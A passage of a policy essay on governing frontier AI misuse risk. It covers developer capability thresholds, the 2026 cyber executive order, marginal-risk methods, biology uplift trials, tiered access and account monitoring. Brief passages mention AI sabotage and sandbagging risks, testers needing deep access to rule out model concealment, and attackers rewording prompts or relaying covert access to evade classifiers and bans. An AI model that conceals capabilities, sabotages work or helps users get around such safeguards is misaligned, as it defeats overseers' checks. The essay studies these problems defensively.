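None of the three companies gives a number for tolerable risk in its policy. OpenAI promises to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and Google DeepMind to reduce it to an acceptable level. Google DeepMind's levels are still partly risk thresholds, because judging whether a model adds expected harm requires estimating how many people would misuse it. OpenAI's High level depends more on what the model can do, which outsiders can check more easily, but it is less closely tied to actual harm.

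### Testing each model against the rule

A threshold applies one rule to many models, but somebody still has to test each model to see whether it has reached the threshold. The earlier problems with scaffolds, computing budgets and checkpoints also affect these tests. If ARC-AGI-3 had measured a dangerous ability and the threshold had been 80%, GPT-6 Astra would have scored below it with the Standard harness and above it with the Provider Adapter.

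Thresholds are therefore an alternative to deciding what to do about each model separately, as the government did in June, but each model must still be assessed. With thresholds, developers know their duties in advance, and equally capable models get equal treatment. That equality mostly holds only within one company, since a model that reached OpenAI's Critical level for biology might not trigger a halt if Anthropic had built it.

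The policies also have to settle when an old result no longer counts. OpenAI applies its framework to:

- every frontier model it plans to release,
- any agent that substantially advances the frontier, including one that only its staff use,
- any major change in how it offers an existing model, such as publishing the weights or allowing fine-tuning, if this makes the earlier reports no longer reasonably applicable, and
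- updates and smaller derived models that turn out to be unexpectedly capable.

A model derived from one that was below the High level ordinarily needs no additional safety measures.

Google DeepMind fully assesses a new frontier model before first releasing it. For later versions, it checks general benchmarks and the model's characteristics after each round of post-training. It repeats the full assessment only if the new version is materially more capable and the increase could undermine the original case for accepting the risk. This rule could catch a change like the one AISI found between two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview, but only if the preliminary check detected it.

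Anthropic has partly separated its reports from individual releases. It publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its publicly deployed models and some internal ones. It adds a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed. It also adds one within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research.

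The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is a voluntary code that developers can use to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. Where the code would require independent outside evaluation of a new model for a given risk, the developer may omit it if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, typically one that has already gone through the full process. A new model meets this standard for that risk if the developer foresees no materially different route to harm, if it scores no higher than the reference model on quick benchmarks, and if no known difference between the models suggests a greater risk.

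Reusing an earlier assessment makes sense for a smaller version of a model that has already passed. But this depends heavily on the quick benchmarks, and equal scores are weak evidence that the models are equally capable if the test harness limited the performance of both.

Most of these triggers depend on what the developer does, not on better scaffolds that other people write. OpenAI says it watches for such advances and reassesses its evaluations "as needed". It sets no schedule, so a model that passed in January might not be tested with tools that appeared in June.

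### The record so far

Developers have often been unable to tell whether a model had reached a capability threshold, and have sometimes applied the corresponding safeguards anyway. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, when it could not rule out that the model had reached its biological-weapons threshold. In February 2026, the company concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for AI research, but acknowledged that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It still published a report on the model's sabotage risks, which its policy required only for models past the threshold.

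This is a sensible response to uncertainty, because an unnecessary classifier does far less harm than a missed weapons capability. It also makes the effective threshold depend on how much doubt a developer will tolerate, so two companies with identical rules and test results could reach different decisions.

Treating a capability level as reached is more disruptive for a developer when it requires a halt to development. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in GPT-6 Astra, which it had not yet released. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High. OpenAI's framework called for halting development at the Critical level until the company had specified adequate safeguards. The company had written in April 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level, but it was still rewriting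 the document on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 1 September it concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. It released the model two days later, with protections that its *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly strengthened.

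Reaching the highest threshold evidently affected OpenAI's conduct, since the company paused some work and added safeguards at some commercial cost. But the release came only 27 days after the first announcement, and OpenAI itself decided what a Critical standard of protection required. Its response is compatible with the 2025 wording if the safeguards were good enough, but that wording gave outsiders no standard by which to judge them.

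A model's rating alone does not determine who may use it. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Cyber the same rating as Astra but made it available to far fewer people. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that on 5 November OpenAI offered the model, which it built to find and exploit security flaws, to a small group of vetted customers. OpenAI's researchers had used it to find 81 previously unknown Firefox vulnerabilities that Mozilla rated as high severity.

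Anthropic weakened its threshold commitments in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Under the present policy, Anthropic promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It will then delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when there is strong evidence that every competitor at that level has contained the risk. Anthropic will then delay until its own protections are at least as good.

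The new promise applies only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that cross its threshold for automated AI research. A model that reached only CB-2 would trigger neither promise, even if it could help a team create something as deadly as COVID-19. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but this leaves the decision to its judgment at the time.

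Its argument for the change is that a pause by one careful company may not make the world safer. If others carry on with weaker protections, the careful company loses its influence and its ability to do safety research at the frontier, and the dangerous capability arrives anyway. This worry is reasonable, but every leading developer could make the same argument, and if all did, none would pause. A threshold set by one company is therefore least reliable when the commercial cost of obeying it is highest, which is a reason for a government to set one that applies to all leading developers.

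### A government threshold for cyber capabilities

The US government took a step toward capability thresholds with Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order requires officials to develop a classified process for testing the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models and to determine the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model is covered, after consulting other officials.

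The order uses the term but does not state the level. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts the classified benchmarks with the EU AI Act's public criteria for classifying models. Secrecy has some justification, because published tests could show attackers which skills the government considers most dangerous, and developers could train their models to do well or badly on them. But secrecy also removes much of the advantage of a threshold, because developers cannot plan for a level they do not know and outsiders cannot check whether the NSA treats similar models alike. The order allows officials to share assessments with developers and researchers, which would help those who receive them.

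Developers take part voluntarily. The order directs officials to design a framework with developers, and Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) says the arrangements include a period for government review before release. The law firm calls the order "voluntary in form" and considers it the administration's first direct involvement in testing frontier models before deployment.

A voluntary review can work much like a licence if developers fear the consequences of refusing it. They had reason to fear them within ten days, when the Commerce Department imposed its export order on Anthropic's two models. The order relied on other legal powers, and nobody has shown that it was connected with the framework, but it showed developers that the government was willing to stop a release it disliked. If companies respond by waiting for official approval, they will face the delays of a licensing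 system without its published criteria or right of appeal.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* takes a milder view and places the order within the government's largely voluntary approach to AI. It expects participating companies to gain closer cooperation on security, but also to face more probing questions about a model's design, training data and safety tests. It warns that attackers could target the federal systems holding this information. The think tank IAPS welcomed the order as the beginning of the institutions the government will need as capabilities grow. Both assessments are plausible. How closely the scheme resembles licensing will depend on what happens to companies that decline to take part or that release a model after an unfavourable review.

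### Risks that the lists leave out

Capability thresholds cover only the risks that somebody has listed, a weakness they share with export-control lists. OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 because it did not fit the definition of severe harm. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* does include a tier for harmful manipulation, and Google DeepMind has an exploratory level for it. Anthropic's current policy has four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for sabotage by AI systems and one for automated research. None covers cyberattacks, even though Anthropic kept Mythos 5 from the public because of its hacking abilities.

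The Mythos decision is also part of the reply, since it shows that a company can restrict a model for reasons outside its thresholds. Companies can also add risks to their lists. OpenAI keeps a second list of risks that it studies but does not yet track closely, including nuclear weapons and sandbagging. A short list also confines strict safeguards to extreme harms, where the burden on legitimate users is easiest to justify. Thresholds would still miss a severe risk that nobody has thought of, but so would most other tests made before release.

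### Vague levels

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, criticizes the High cyber level as vague and objects that it depends on automation, because a model could make human hackers far more effective before it automated their work. The commentary also says it is unclear how much assurance OpenAI would require from its safeguards against misuse.

The first criticism points to a real gap. A model that made a skilled criminal ten times as productive but always needed his guidance might automate nothing from end to end. OpenAI could still rate it High, because the definition covers any removal of existing bottlenecks and gives automation as an example. But a company eager to release a model might read the definition more narrowly.

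More precise wording can still be hard to apply. Anthropic has repeatedly revised its threshold for automated research, most recently in July 2026, and admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". One criterion is whether AI has doubled the rate of progress. If the rate would have halved without AI tools but stayed constant with them, AI would have doubled it, yet nobody would observe any acceleration. Anthropic decided that this should not count, because the threshold is meant to detect runaway improvement.

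Defenders of flexible wording can reasonably argue that a precise test soon becomes outdated. Anthropic gave up tests specified in advance in 2024 because they might miss new risks or be too cautious, and it now relies on a reasoned case about each risk. A published case can be more informative than a score, but it is also harder to fail, because a company can always adjust its argument but has little room to dispute that a score of 85% exceeds a limit of 80%.

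### Developers who grade themselves

The same company usually writes the threshold, tests the model and decides whether it has passed, and that company stands to gain from the release. It can also change the threshold's definition. Anthropic revised CB-2 on 26 May 2026, two weeks before it released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic says the revision better reflects the threat it is concerned about, and the timing does not disprove this. But outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company revised a threshold to correct it or because the change suited the company.

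Similar doubts apply to Google DeepMind's framework. The generally favourable review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the new tracked levels but criticises the framework for relying on internal judgment with little outside accountability.

Companies have begun to let in outside assessors. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from inside the company. The arrangements include rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. They could provide the deep access that METR says testers need to rule out concealment. Their value will depend on what the assessors may see and publish, and on whether their remit covers decisions about whether a model has reached a threshold.

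Anthropic's rules on outside review are more limited. The company must obtain a full external review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and its public version omits important information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review. A separate check, roughly once a year, covers whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate.

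Anthropic itself doubts that this is the best arrangement. It thinks that outside bodies should probably decide which developers must make a safety case and whether each case is good enough, and that countries should agree on common standards of evidence. These bodies would need enough staff, computing power and access to run their own tests of the models, or they would have to rely on developers' accounts of their work.

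## Assessing the deployment: who gets access, and with what safeguards

OpenAI gave Astra and GPT-6 Cyber the same capability rating but offered them to very different groups of customers. The company could not decide from the rating alone who should have each model, or on what terms. In a deployment assessment, the assessor decides both questions directly by considering the model together with its users, tools, safeguards and surroundings. The assessor may approve one deployment of a model while rejecting another.

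Safety engineers have long assessed systems for the setting in which they will be used. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a humanoid robot. In a care home it may touch frail people who move unpredictably, so its designers need to limit the force it can use. In a factory the people at risk are mostly maintenance staff, who need to be able to switch off its autonomy before they approach. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a defined setting, so the robot needs one for the care home and another for the factory.

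Some engineering standards also let a manufacturer analyse a component without knowing how customers will use it. McDermid and colleagues have found this difficult, because the analyst must consider every possible use. One of them advised on an electric motor that could drive a single wheel or a whole axle, and covering all the arrangements was harder than analysing one actual car. A general-purpose model has far more possible uses than a motor, which is a good reason to assess deployments, but it also means somebody has to do a great many assessments.

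According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), many safety frameworks from AI companies focus on what models can do and tend to do, and consider the deployment context less systematically.

### Marginal risk in six steps

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out a method for estimating marginal risk. They designed it for open-weight models, but the steps suit any kind of release. One of their two worked examples is the use of AI to find software vulnerabilities automatically:

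1. **Identify the threat.** Individual hackers, small groups or states might use a model to search for flaws they can exploit.
2. **Describe the risk without the model.** Attackers already have automated tools, such as fuzzers, which feed a program unusual inputs until something breaks. An attacker needs only one flaw, while a defender has to deal with all of them.
3. **Describe the existing defences.** Defenders can run the same tools first, pay outsiders to report flaws, and layer their protections so that one flaw does not expose everything.
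4. **Look for evidence of added risk.** In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded in automating the search with open models.
5. **Consider how easily defences could adapt.** Language models can make fuzzers more thorough and help to spot attacks on running systems.
6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.** The analysis assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence.

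Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low. They judged it considerable in their other example, sexual images of real people made without consent. Users could fine-tune open models to depict a particular person, the images had already harmed people, and plausible defences were hard to find. A single overall rating for open image and language models would have hidden this difference.

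They also checked seven earlier misuse studies against the six steps and found the risk analysis incomplete in six. The gaps did not make those studies wrong. Researchers had examined different steps and made different assumptions, which helped explain why they disagreed so sharply.

The low rating for vulnerability detection is now out of date. In AISI's 2026 tests, two Astra models broke into the hardest simulated network, which casts particular doubt on the assumption about attack and defence. Because Kapoor and colleagues wrote their assumptions down, a later assessor can see which ones to re-examine. Developers can also help make one of these assumptions true by giving defenders a powerful model before anyone else.

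The method is not enough on its own to decide whether to release a model. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that it offers no way to weigh added risk against the benefits of releasing a model or the harms of withholding it, and that it does not cover risks nobody has thought of.

### The rising baseline

Marginal risk depends on what else is available, so each release makes the next one look safer. Suppose attackers succeed 0.1% of the time with older tools, and two developers each have a model that would raise this to 0.5%. The first to release adds 0.4 percentage points. If attackers can use either model equally well, the second adds nothing and can truthfully report zero marginal risk. Neither developer can then lower the risk by withdrawing its model alone, but withdrawing both could return it to 0.1%.

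A fixed baseline, such as OpenAI's comparison with the tools of 2021, avoids this problem. OpenAI's full wording, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, also covers harm that existing tools could not produce at that scale, at that cost or for that kind of attacker. It would therefore cover a model that let novices cause harm that only states could cause before.

But a fixed baseline can exaggerate what one company could achieve by withholding its model. In the example, the second developer's model would raise attackers' chances fivefold when measured against that baseline, yet withholding it would prevent nothing. Kapoor and colleagues allow for more than one baseline, and an assessor needs both of these. Restricting a model should help if it looks dangerous against both. If it looks dangerous only against the older tools, the remedy has to be better defences or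 a rule that binds every developer.

### Environment, attacker and capability

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applies a framework that the lab wrote with Concordia AI. It analyses each risk in terms of the deployment environment, the threat source and the enabling capability, because a threat becomes real only through a particular combination of the three. For example, a model that can correct failed virology experiments poses a different risk on an anonymous public website than in a hospital laboratory where the staff are known and the samples are locked up.

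The framework uses this analysis to draw a red line for each risk, marking an intolerable outcome, and a yellow line that gives early warning. In the green zone, below the yellow line, developers may deploy a model routinely and keep monitoring it. In the yellow zone, they need stronger safeguards and controlled deployment, and in the red zone they must suspend development, deployment or both.

Shanghai AI Lab tested 18 models available by July 2025 and found none in the red zone. Most fell in the yellow zone for persuasion. For biological and chemical risks, the laboratory could not rule out that most were in the yellow zone too, and said a firmer answer would need detailed threat modelling. The lines between zones came from an analysis of context, but the laboratory assigned the zones to models. A customer who wanted to know whether a particular product was safe would still have to work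 out how its users and safeguards affected the risk.

The U.S. AI Safety Institute gives more attention to individual deployments in its draft guidance on misuse. It asks developers to list each planned deployment, including how many people would have access and how much, and then to estimate the risk that remains with safeguards in place. If they cannot manage that risk adequately, they should consider changing or delaying the deployment. The institute also suggests a margin of safety, because after release attackers will keep learning how to misuse a model and get past its safeguards. The margin should be larger when the possible harm is more severe or less certain.

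A model falls within the guidance because of what it can do, even if the public receives it only with safeguards. This is sensible because a developer could otherwise avoid the assessment by claiming that its safeguards work, which is partly what the assessment is meant to check.

The latest version of the guidance is still the second public draft, from January 2025. NIST, the institute's parent body, says it revised the first draft after comments from more than 70 experts. The second comment period closed on 15 March 2025, and Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* lists the guidance as still in consultation. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST also plans to update its incident-response guidance for AI and may include a section on misuse.

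### Measuring uplift in a laboratory

How much a model helps depends on what its user lacks. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from a Washington think tank, describes an attack as feasible once the attacker has enough resources. Novices, experts and states start with different amounts, and a model may supply some of what they lack. For example, it can explain uranium enrichment but cannot supply centrifuges.

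Researchers measure uplift by giving some people a model, withholding it from others, and comparing how well they do. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 77 of them could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while 76 had only the internet. The models ran without safety classifiers.

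The participants worked on five tasks that stood in for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA, and produce a harmless virus. Hong and colleagues set the goals but gave no instructions, and participants had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had submitted them.

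Four of the 77 people with AI help completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the difference could easily be due to chance.

Some results suggested that the models helped. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that just missed conventional statistical significance. The AI group also finished that task about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

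The trial was too small to rule out a substantial effect on the core sequence. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but only 6.6% of the internet group succeeded. At that rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the rate to about 12%.

They therefore ran a further analysis after seeing the results, pooling all five tasks and allowing for differences in the tasks' difficulty and the participants' skill. They estimated that AI help multiplied the success rate for a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They also estimated a probability of about 86% that it helped at all. For the core sequence, the estimate was 1.32, even though slightly fewer people in the AI group finished it, because the analysis also draws on the other tasks.

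A post-hoc estimate is weaker evidence than one from an analysis the researchers specified in advance. The top of the interval also matters more for safety than the middle. In the earlier calculation with 1,000 potential attackers, risk reached the tolerable limit when a model doubled the chance of success, and this trial does not rule out a doubling.

### From test scores to real attackers

Results from written and computer-based tests are more alarming. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to language models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The reported figure of "4.16×" is a ratio of odds; accuracy itself rose by a factor of about 3.4. On one coding task, average scores were 0.778 with a model and 0.167 without. The models failed to help only on long written virology questions. CSIS cites another study in which non-experts with a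 model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for recovering a virus.

These studies tested people as well as models, so the difference between what models and their users can do does not fully explain why the results differ from those of the laboratory trial. The type of work also matters, because a novice can copy a good written answer from a model but still has to keep the cells alive. The comparison is rough because the studies differed in their participants, tasks and models.

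Hong and colleagues offer two explanations for why models that do so well on biology benchmarks helped novices so little. The first is that experts write the benchmark questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or may not notice a wrong answer. In the DNA-assembly task, the models often suggested incorrect sequences and materials. The second is that participants may not have gotten the best performance out of the models. Four in ten of the AI group never uploaded an image, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. However, people who used the models more heavily did no better at growing cells, so more use alone would probably not have closed the gap.

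A high benchmark score is good evidence that a model can supply an answer, but poor evidence of how much the model would help a novice build a weapon. Even if a model helps novices only a little, it may help experts more. In work that CSIS describes, researchers used AI to design thousands of possible genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They synthesised and tested nearly 300 and obtained 16 working viruses. The project needed expert researchers, specially trained models and extensive laboratory work, so it is weak evidence about novices, but it suggests that AI can greatly help people who already have most of the expertise and resources they need.

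The trial cannot show how much the models of 2026 would help, even for novices. Hong and colleagues warn against treating its result as a worst-case estimate and note that newer biology systems make far fewer errors in analysing DNA sequences. A repeat of the trial might find a much larger effect if wrong sequences were the main obstacle, or about the same effect if the main obstacle was a lack of manual skill. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, so its success rates do not give the chance of a real attack.

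The trial's results also cannot be used to judge any one model, because participants switched freely between models, and OpenAI released GPT-5 and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 while it was running. Hong and colleagues measured the effect of access to a changing set of products, which is closer to what a deployment assessor wants to know than a rating of one model is.

Trials like this are slow. The results appeared about six months after the laboratory work ended, and by then developers had released newer models. Such trials can still show how far to trust quicker methods, including expert judgment. In a survey, specialists and skilled forecasters had predicted success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it, far above the actual rates. The researchers had expected growing cells to be hard without a teacher, but it was easier than they thought, while DNA assembly and virus production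 were harder. An assessor who relies on experts to say which barriers will stop an attacker could therefore overestimate or underestimate a barrier.

### Tiered access

If the danger depends on the user, a developer can offer different users different capabilities or safeguards. The U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests limiting the riskiest versions or features to people who are less likely to misuse them and to settings that are easier to monitor. CSIS likewise recommends structured access for models with strong hacking capabilities.

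Anthropic does this through Project Glasswing, which has given selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, and later Mythos 5, for defensive security work. Since the export order, Anthropic has limited Mythos 5 to US organisations it has vetted.

OpenAI uses more tiers. The public version of Astra refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks, and can be stricter with users flagged as high risk. Axios reported in September that OpenAI would limit Astra's full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. At launch, OpenAI said it planned to widen access and loosen the cyber safeguards through a programme called Daybreak. A further tier, GPT-6 Cyber, is for vetted customers.

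There is more evidence that AI can help defenders in general than that these programmes do. CSIS counts Glasswing and Daybreak among significant breakthroughs in repairing software, but it gives no figures for either and does not discuss what Anthropic or OpenAI logs. Its figures come from other projects. Systems in a US government competition found 18 previously unknown vulnerabilities and produced 11 patches, and Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 events from the July intrusion in hours instead of days. OpenAI's own researchers found the 81 Firefox vulnerabilities credited to GPT-6 Cyber, so they show what the model can do but not how outside customers use it.

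To test tiered access fairly, evaluators would need to know how many flaws the admitted organisations repaired, how many of those they would have found with an ordinary model, and whether anybody misused the access. Detecting misuse depends on logs, which is why CSIS wants agencies that buy frontier systems to require them.

Fable 5 uses a different form of tiering. It sends blocked requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, so the tier depends on the request. This makes a false alarm less costly. In the earlier filter example, a wrong refusal cost a programmer $5, and the break-even point was about $505 of damage per malicious request. If the weaker model's answer saves the programmer $4 of that loss, the break-even point falls to about $101.

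An attacker also gets the weaker model's answer. If that answer lets him do half as much damage as the stronger model's would have, the filter prevents only half the harm, and the break-even point rises to about $202. Routing therefore withholds only the stronger model's additional capability. If Anthropic was right that Opus 4.8 could find the same vulnerabilities that Amazon's researchers found with Fable 5, routing those requests would have withheld little from an attacker, but Fable 5 would also have added little risk by answering them. Routing matters for harder attacks, where the gap between the two models is larger.

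### Checking who the users are

A provider that offers tiered access has to decide whom to trust. Users can lie about their purposes, but the provider can check facts that a single request does not reveal. It can confirm a customer's identity, ask an employer what the customer does, or require proof that the customer controls the network they want to test. Although these checks do not prove good intentions, a named customer has more to lose than an anonymous one, because the provider can close the account and help the police find its owner.

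Suppose 10,000 people apply for access and 10 of them are malicious. The provider's checks reject 9 of the 10 and 20% of the legitimate applicants. The provider therefore admits 7,992 legitimate users and 1 malicious one, so the malicious share falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 8,000. Whether that is good enough depends on what the remaining attacker can do before somebody notices. Vetting also doesn't stop an attacker who later steals an honest customer's account.

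In biology, admitting trained scientists with a laboratory on their qualifications alone could give the strongest model to the people best able to misuse it. CSIS warns that AI may add most to the abilities of well-equipped laboratories and capable insiders. Almost all of these scientists have good reasons for wanting the model, and many already work under biosafety rules, so a provider need not exclude them. But it does need evidence that they are trustworthy as well as skilled, such as an institution that takes responsibility for their work.

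### Defenders left outside

In the same example, the checks also turn away 1,998 legitimate applicants. Many of them would probably be small organisations, since a bank is more likely to have a security team and a compliance officer than a village clinic or a volunteer who maintains free software. Small organisations are also often the least able to protect themselves without help.

People without access can still benefit from other people's access. When Mozilla repairs a flaw in Firefox, everyone who installs the update is safer, whether or not they can use GPT-6 Cyber. A programme that favours the makers of widely used software may therefore protect more people than one that admits the same number of ordinary companies. CSIS wants the government to make sure that defenders have secure access, and points to GOLD EAGLE, a new clearinghouse for coordinating the discovery and repair of vulnerabilities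 with AI. But repairs to widely used software do not protect a clinic that relies on a program written for it by a local contractor, because nobody with access has a reason to examine that code.

Access can also widen over time. The U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests that a developer start with a limited audience, for example by working with security professionals to fix bugs before a wider release. Smaller defenders then have to wait, but they eventually get access. The delay is worthwhile only if the first users fix the vulnerabilities they find, and fixes may lag behind, as they did in the government competition, where the systems patched fewer vulnerabilities than they found.

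The case for the delay also weakens when another developer offers a comparable model to everyone. Attackers can then use that model, so the restriction no longer keeps much from them. Defenders can use it too, but those who depend on the restricted product have to switch or go without. A developer that restricts access this way therefore needs to reconsider its admission rules when rivals release models, as well as when its own model changes.

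## Monitoring how models are actually used

After deciding whom to admit, a provider can monitor what those customers do. Tests before release show what people could do with a model, while monitoring shows what they actually do with it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a studio that ran more than 20 dating apps on which AI personas posed as people. The Tribune's *Spying, bioweapons, surveillance* reports that a group in Yemen used Claude to develop guidance software for rockets and missiles. Neither use appears in Anthropic's capability thresholds, but its investigators could still recognise both and act. Unlike export lists and thresholds, monitoring therefore does not need a complete list of dangerous uses in advance, but it can detect a use only after it has begun.

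### From a flag to a ban

Monitoring usually begins with a classifier that checks requests or answers for signs of abuse. It may block the exchange, or let it through and flag it. Staff then review the account behind the flagged exchange and investigate if it still looks suspicious. Depending on what they find, they may suspend the account, warn victims, inform the authorities and other companies, and eventually publish the case.

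Anthropic took most of these steps in a case from May 2026. A classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research on making a virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The application described civilian researchers but placed the work at a military research institute. This combination led Anthropic to investigate, even though the classifier had blocked every related exchange. The investigators found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the networks that relayed the traffic, and shared its findings with governments and affected AI companies.

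The platform's operator returned within days. While Anthropic kept finding and banning accounts, Claude helped edit written results of the same virus research. The investigation had uncovered far more than could be seen from the blocked request, but the bans interrupted the activity without ending it.

A lead that looks minor can also start a larger investigation. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how an inquiry into AI-generated social media posts led to a fake research institute with a website of copied academic work. When the abuse has identifiable victims, the provider can help them directly. Anthropic did this after finding that suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and demands payment, were using Claude to break into companies.

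Providers then use what they learn to improve their safeguards. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses a year of Anthropic's bans for hacking. It reports that the company has since updated its classifiers and now sends some requests that could come from either attackers or defenders through a programme that verifies security professionals.

### Why an account is easier to judge than a request

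When malicious requests are rare, even an accurate filter blocks more innocent requests than malicious ones. A provider that follows an account over time can do better because it can combine several pieces of evidence.

Suppose a provider has 1 million accounts, 1 in 10,000 of them malicious, and a check that is right 99% of the time for malicious and legitimate accounts alike. A flag is then 99 times as likely on a malicious account as on a legitimate one (0.99 ÷ 0.01), so each flag multiplies the odds of malice by 99:

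Odds of malice after n flags = (1 ÷ 9,999) × 99ⁿ

If the provider checks every account three times, and the results are independent, the numbers fall as follows:

| Flags in a row | Malicious accounts left | Legitimate accounts left | Chance that such an account is malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| 1 | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| 2 | 98 | 100 | 50% |
| 3 | 97 | 1 | 99% |

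Three flags would justify a suspension in most people's eyes, and the provider would still catch 97 of the 100 malicious accounts.

In practice, flags on the same account are correlated, because the same innocent people keep setting off the filter. For example, companies pay penetration testers to attack their systems, so a tester's routine requests look suspicious. Suppose that 1 legitimate account in 1,000 always triggers a flag, while the overall error rate stays at 1%. After three flags, about 1,000 of these accounts remain alongside the 97 malicious ones, and the chance of malice is about 9%, instead of the 99% for independent flags. Misses are also correlated, because an attacker who finds a wording that evades the filter will use it again.

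The number of checks matters as well. Three flags in three checks are strong evidence, but at a 1% false-positive rate, an innocent customer who sends 300 requests would collect about three flags by chance. Suspending every account at its third flag would mostly punish heavy users.

Extra evidence is most useful when it is of a different kind from the first flag. Reviewers can check whether an account shares its infrastructure with banned accounts, or what its requests accomplish together. In the dating-app case, each exchange looked like ordinary role-play, but over two weeks in April 2026 the studio's accounts ran more than 4,700 personas, which talked to at least 25,000 people and were instructed never to admit to being automated. Another customer was buying equipment for Russian government and defence users. His requests for price quotes and supplier details were "individually mundane",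 in Anthropic's words, but he had also used Claude to write briefings that described the purchases as a way around European trade controls.

Counting suspicious acts works less well. Guru and colleagues gave 832 banned accounts a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the threat the user posed, how much the model could help, and the actual or potential impact. The number of hacking techniques an account used correlated only weakly with its score (0.27). The group they considered most dangerous scored 100 with 30 techniques, while several low-risk accounts used more. That group differed in having built software through which Claude could link the techniques into a whole attack. A reviewer would have to follow the sequence of actions to notice this.

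Even a complete account history may leave the user's purpose unclear. Anthropic describes five cases of biological research with possible weapons uses but does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, called the question "an incredibly nuanced situation", The Tribune reports. In the two cases that involved toxins, Anthropic banned the accounts for using Claude from unsupported countries. That rule is much easier to apply than a judgment about intent, but it does not cover a scientist who does the same work in a supported country. Anthropic concludes that advanced biological capabilities are safe to offer only through programmes for trusted users. Monitoring can therefore supplement customer vetting but does not replace it.

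### Studying usage without reading conversations

Investigators who read conversations intrude on people who are mostly innocent. *Clio* (2024) introduced Anthropic's system for studying how people use Claude while protecting their privacy. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how private information might be extracted from such systems, describes its main steps:

1. A language model writes a short description of each conversation, such as what the user asked for, and leaves out personal details.
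2. Software groups similar descriptions into clusters and discards any cluster with few conversations (fewer than 50, for example) or few users.
3. A model summarises each remaining cluster.
4. Another model grades the summary's privacy from 1, for one that contains names or locations, to 5, for one with only general details.

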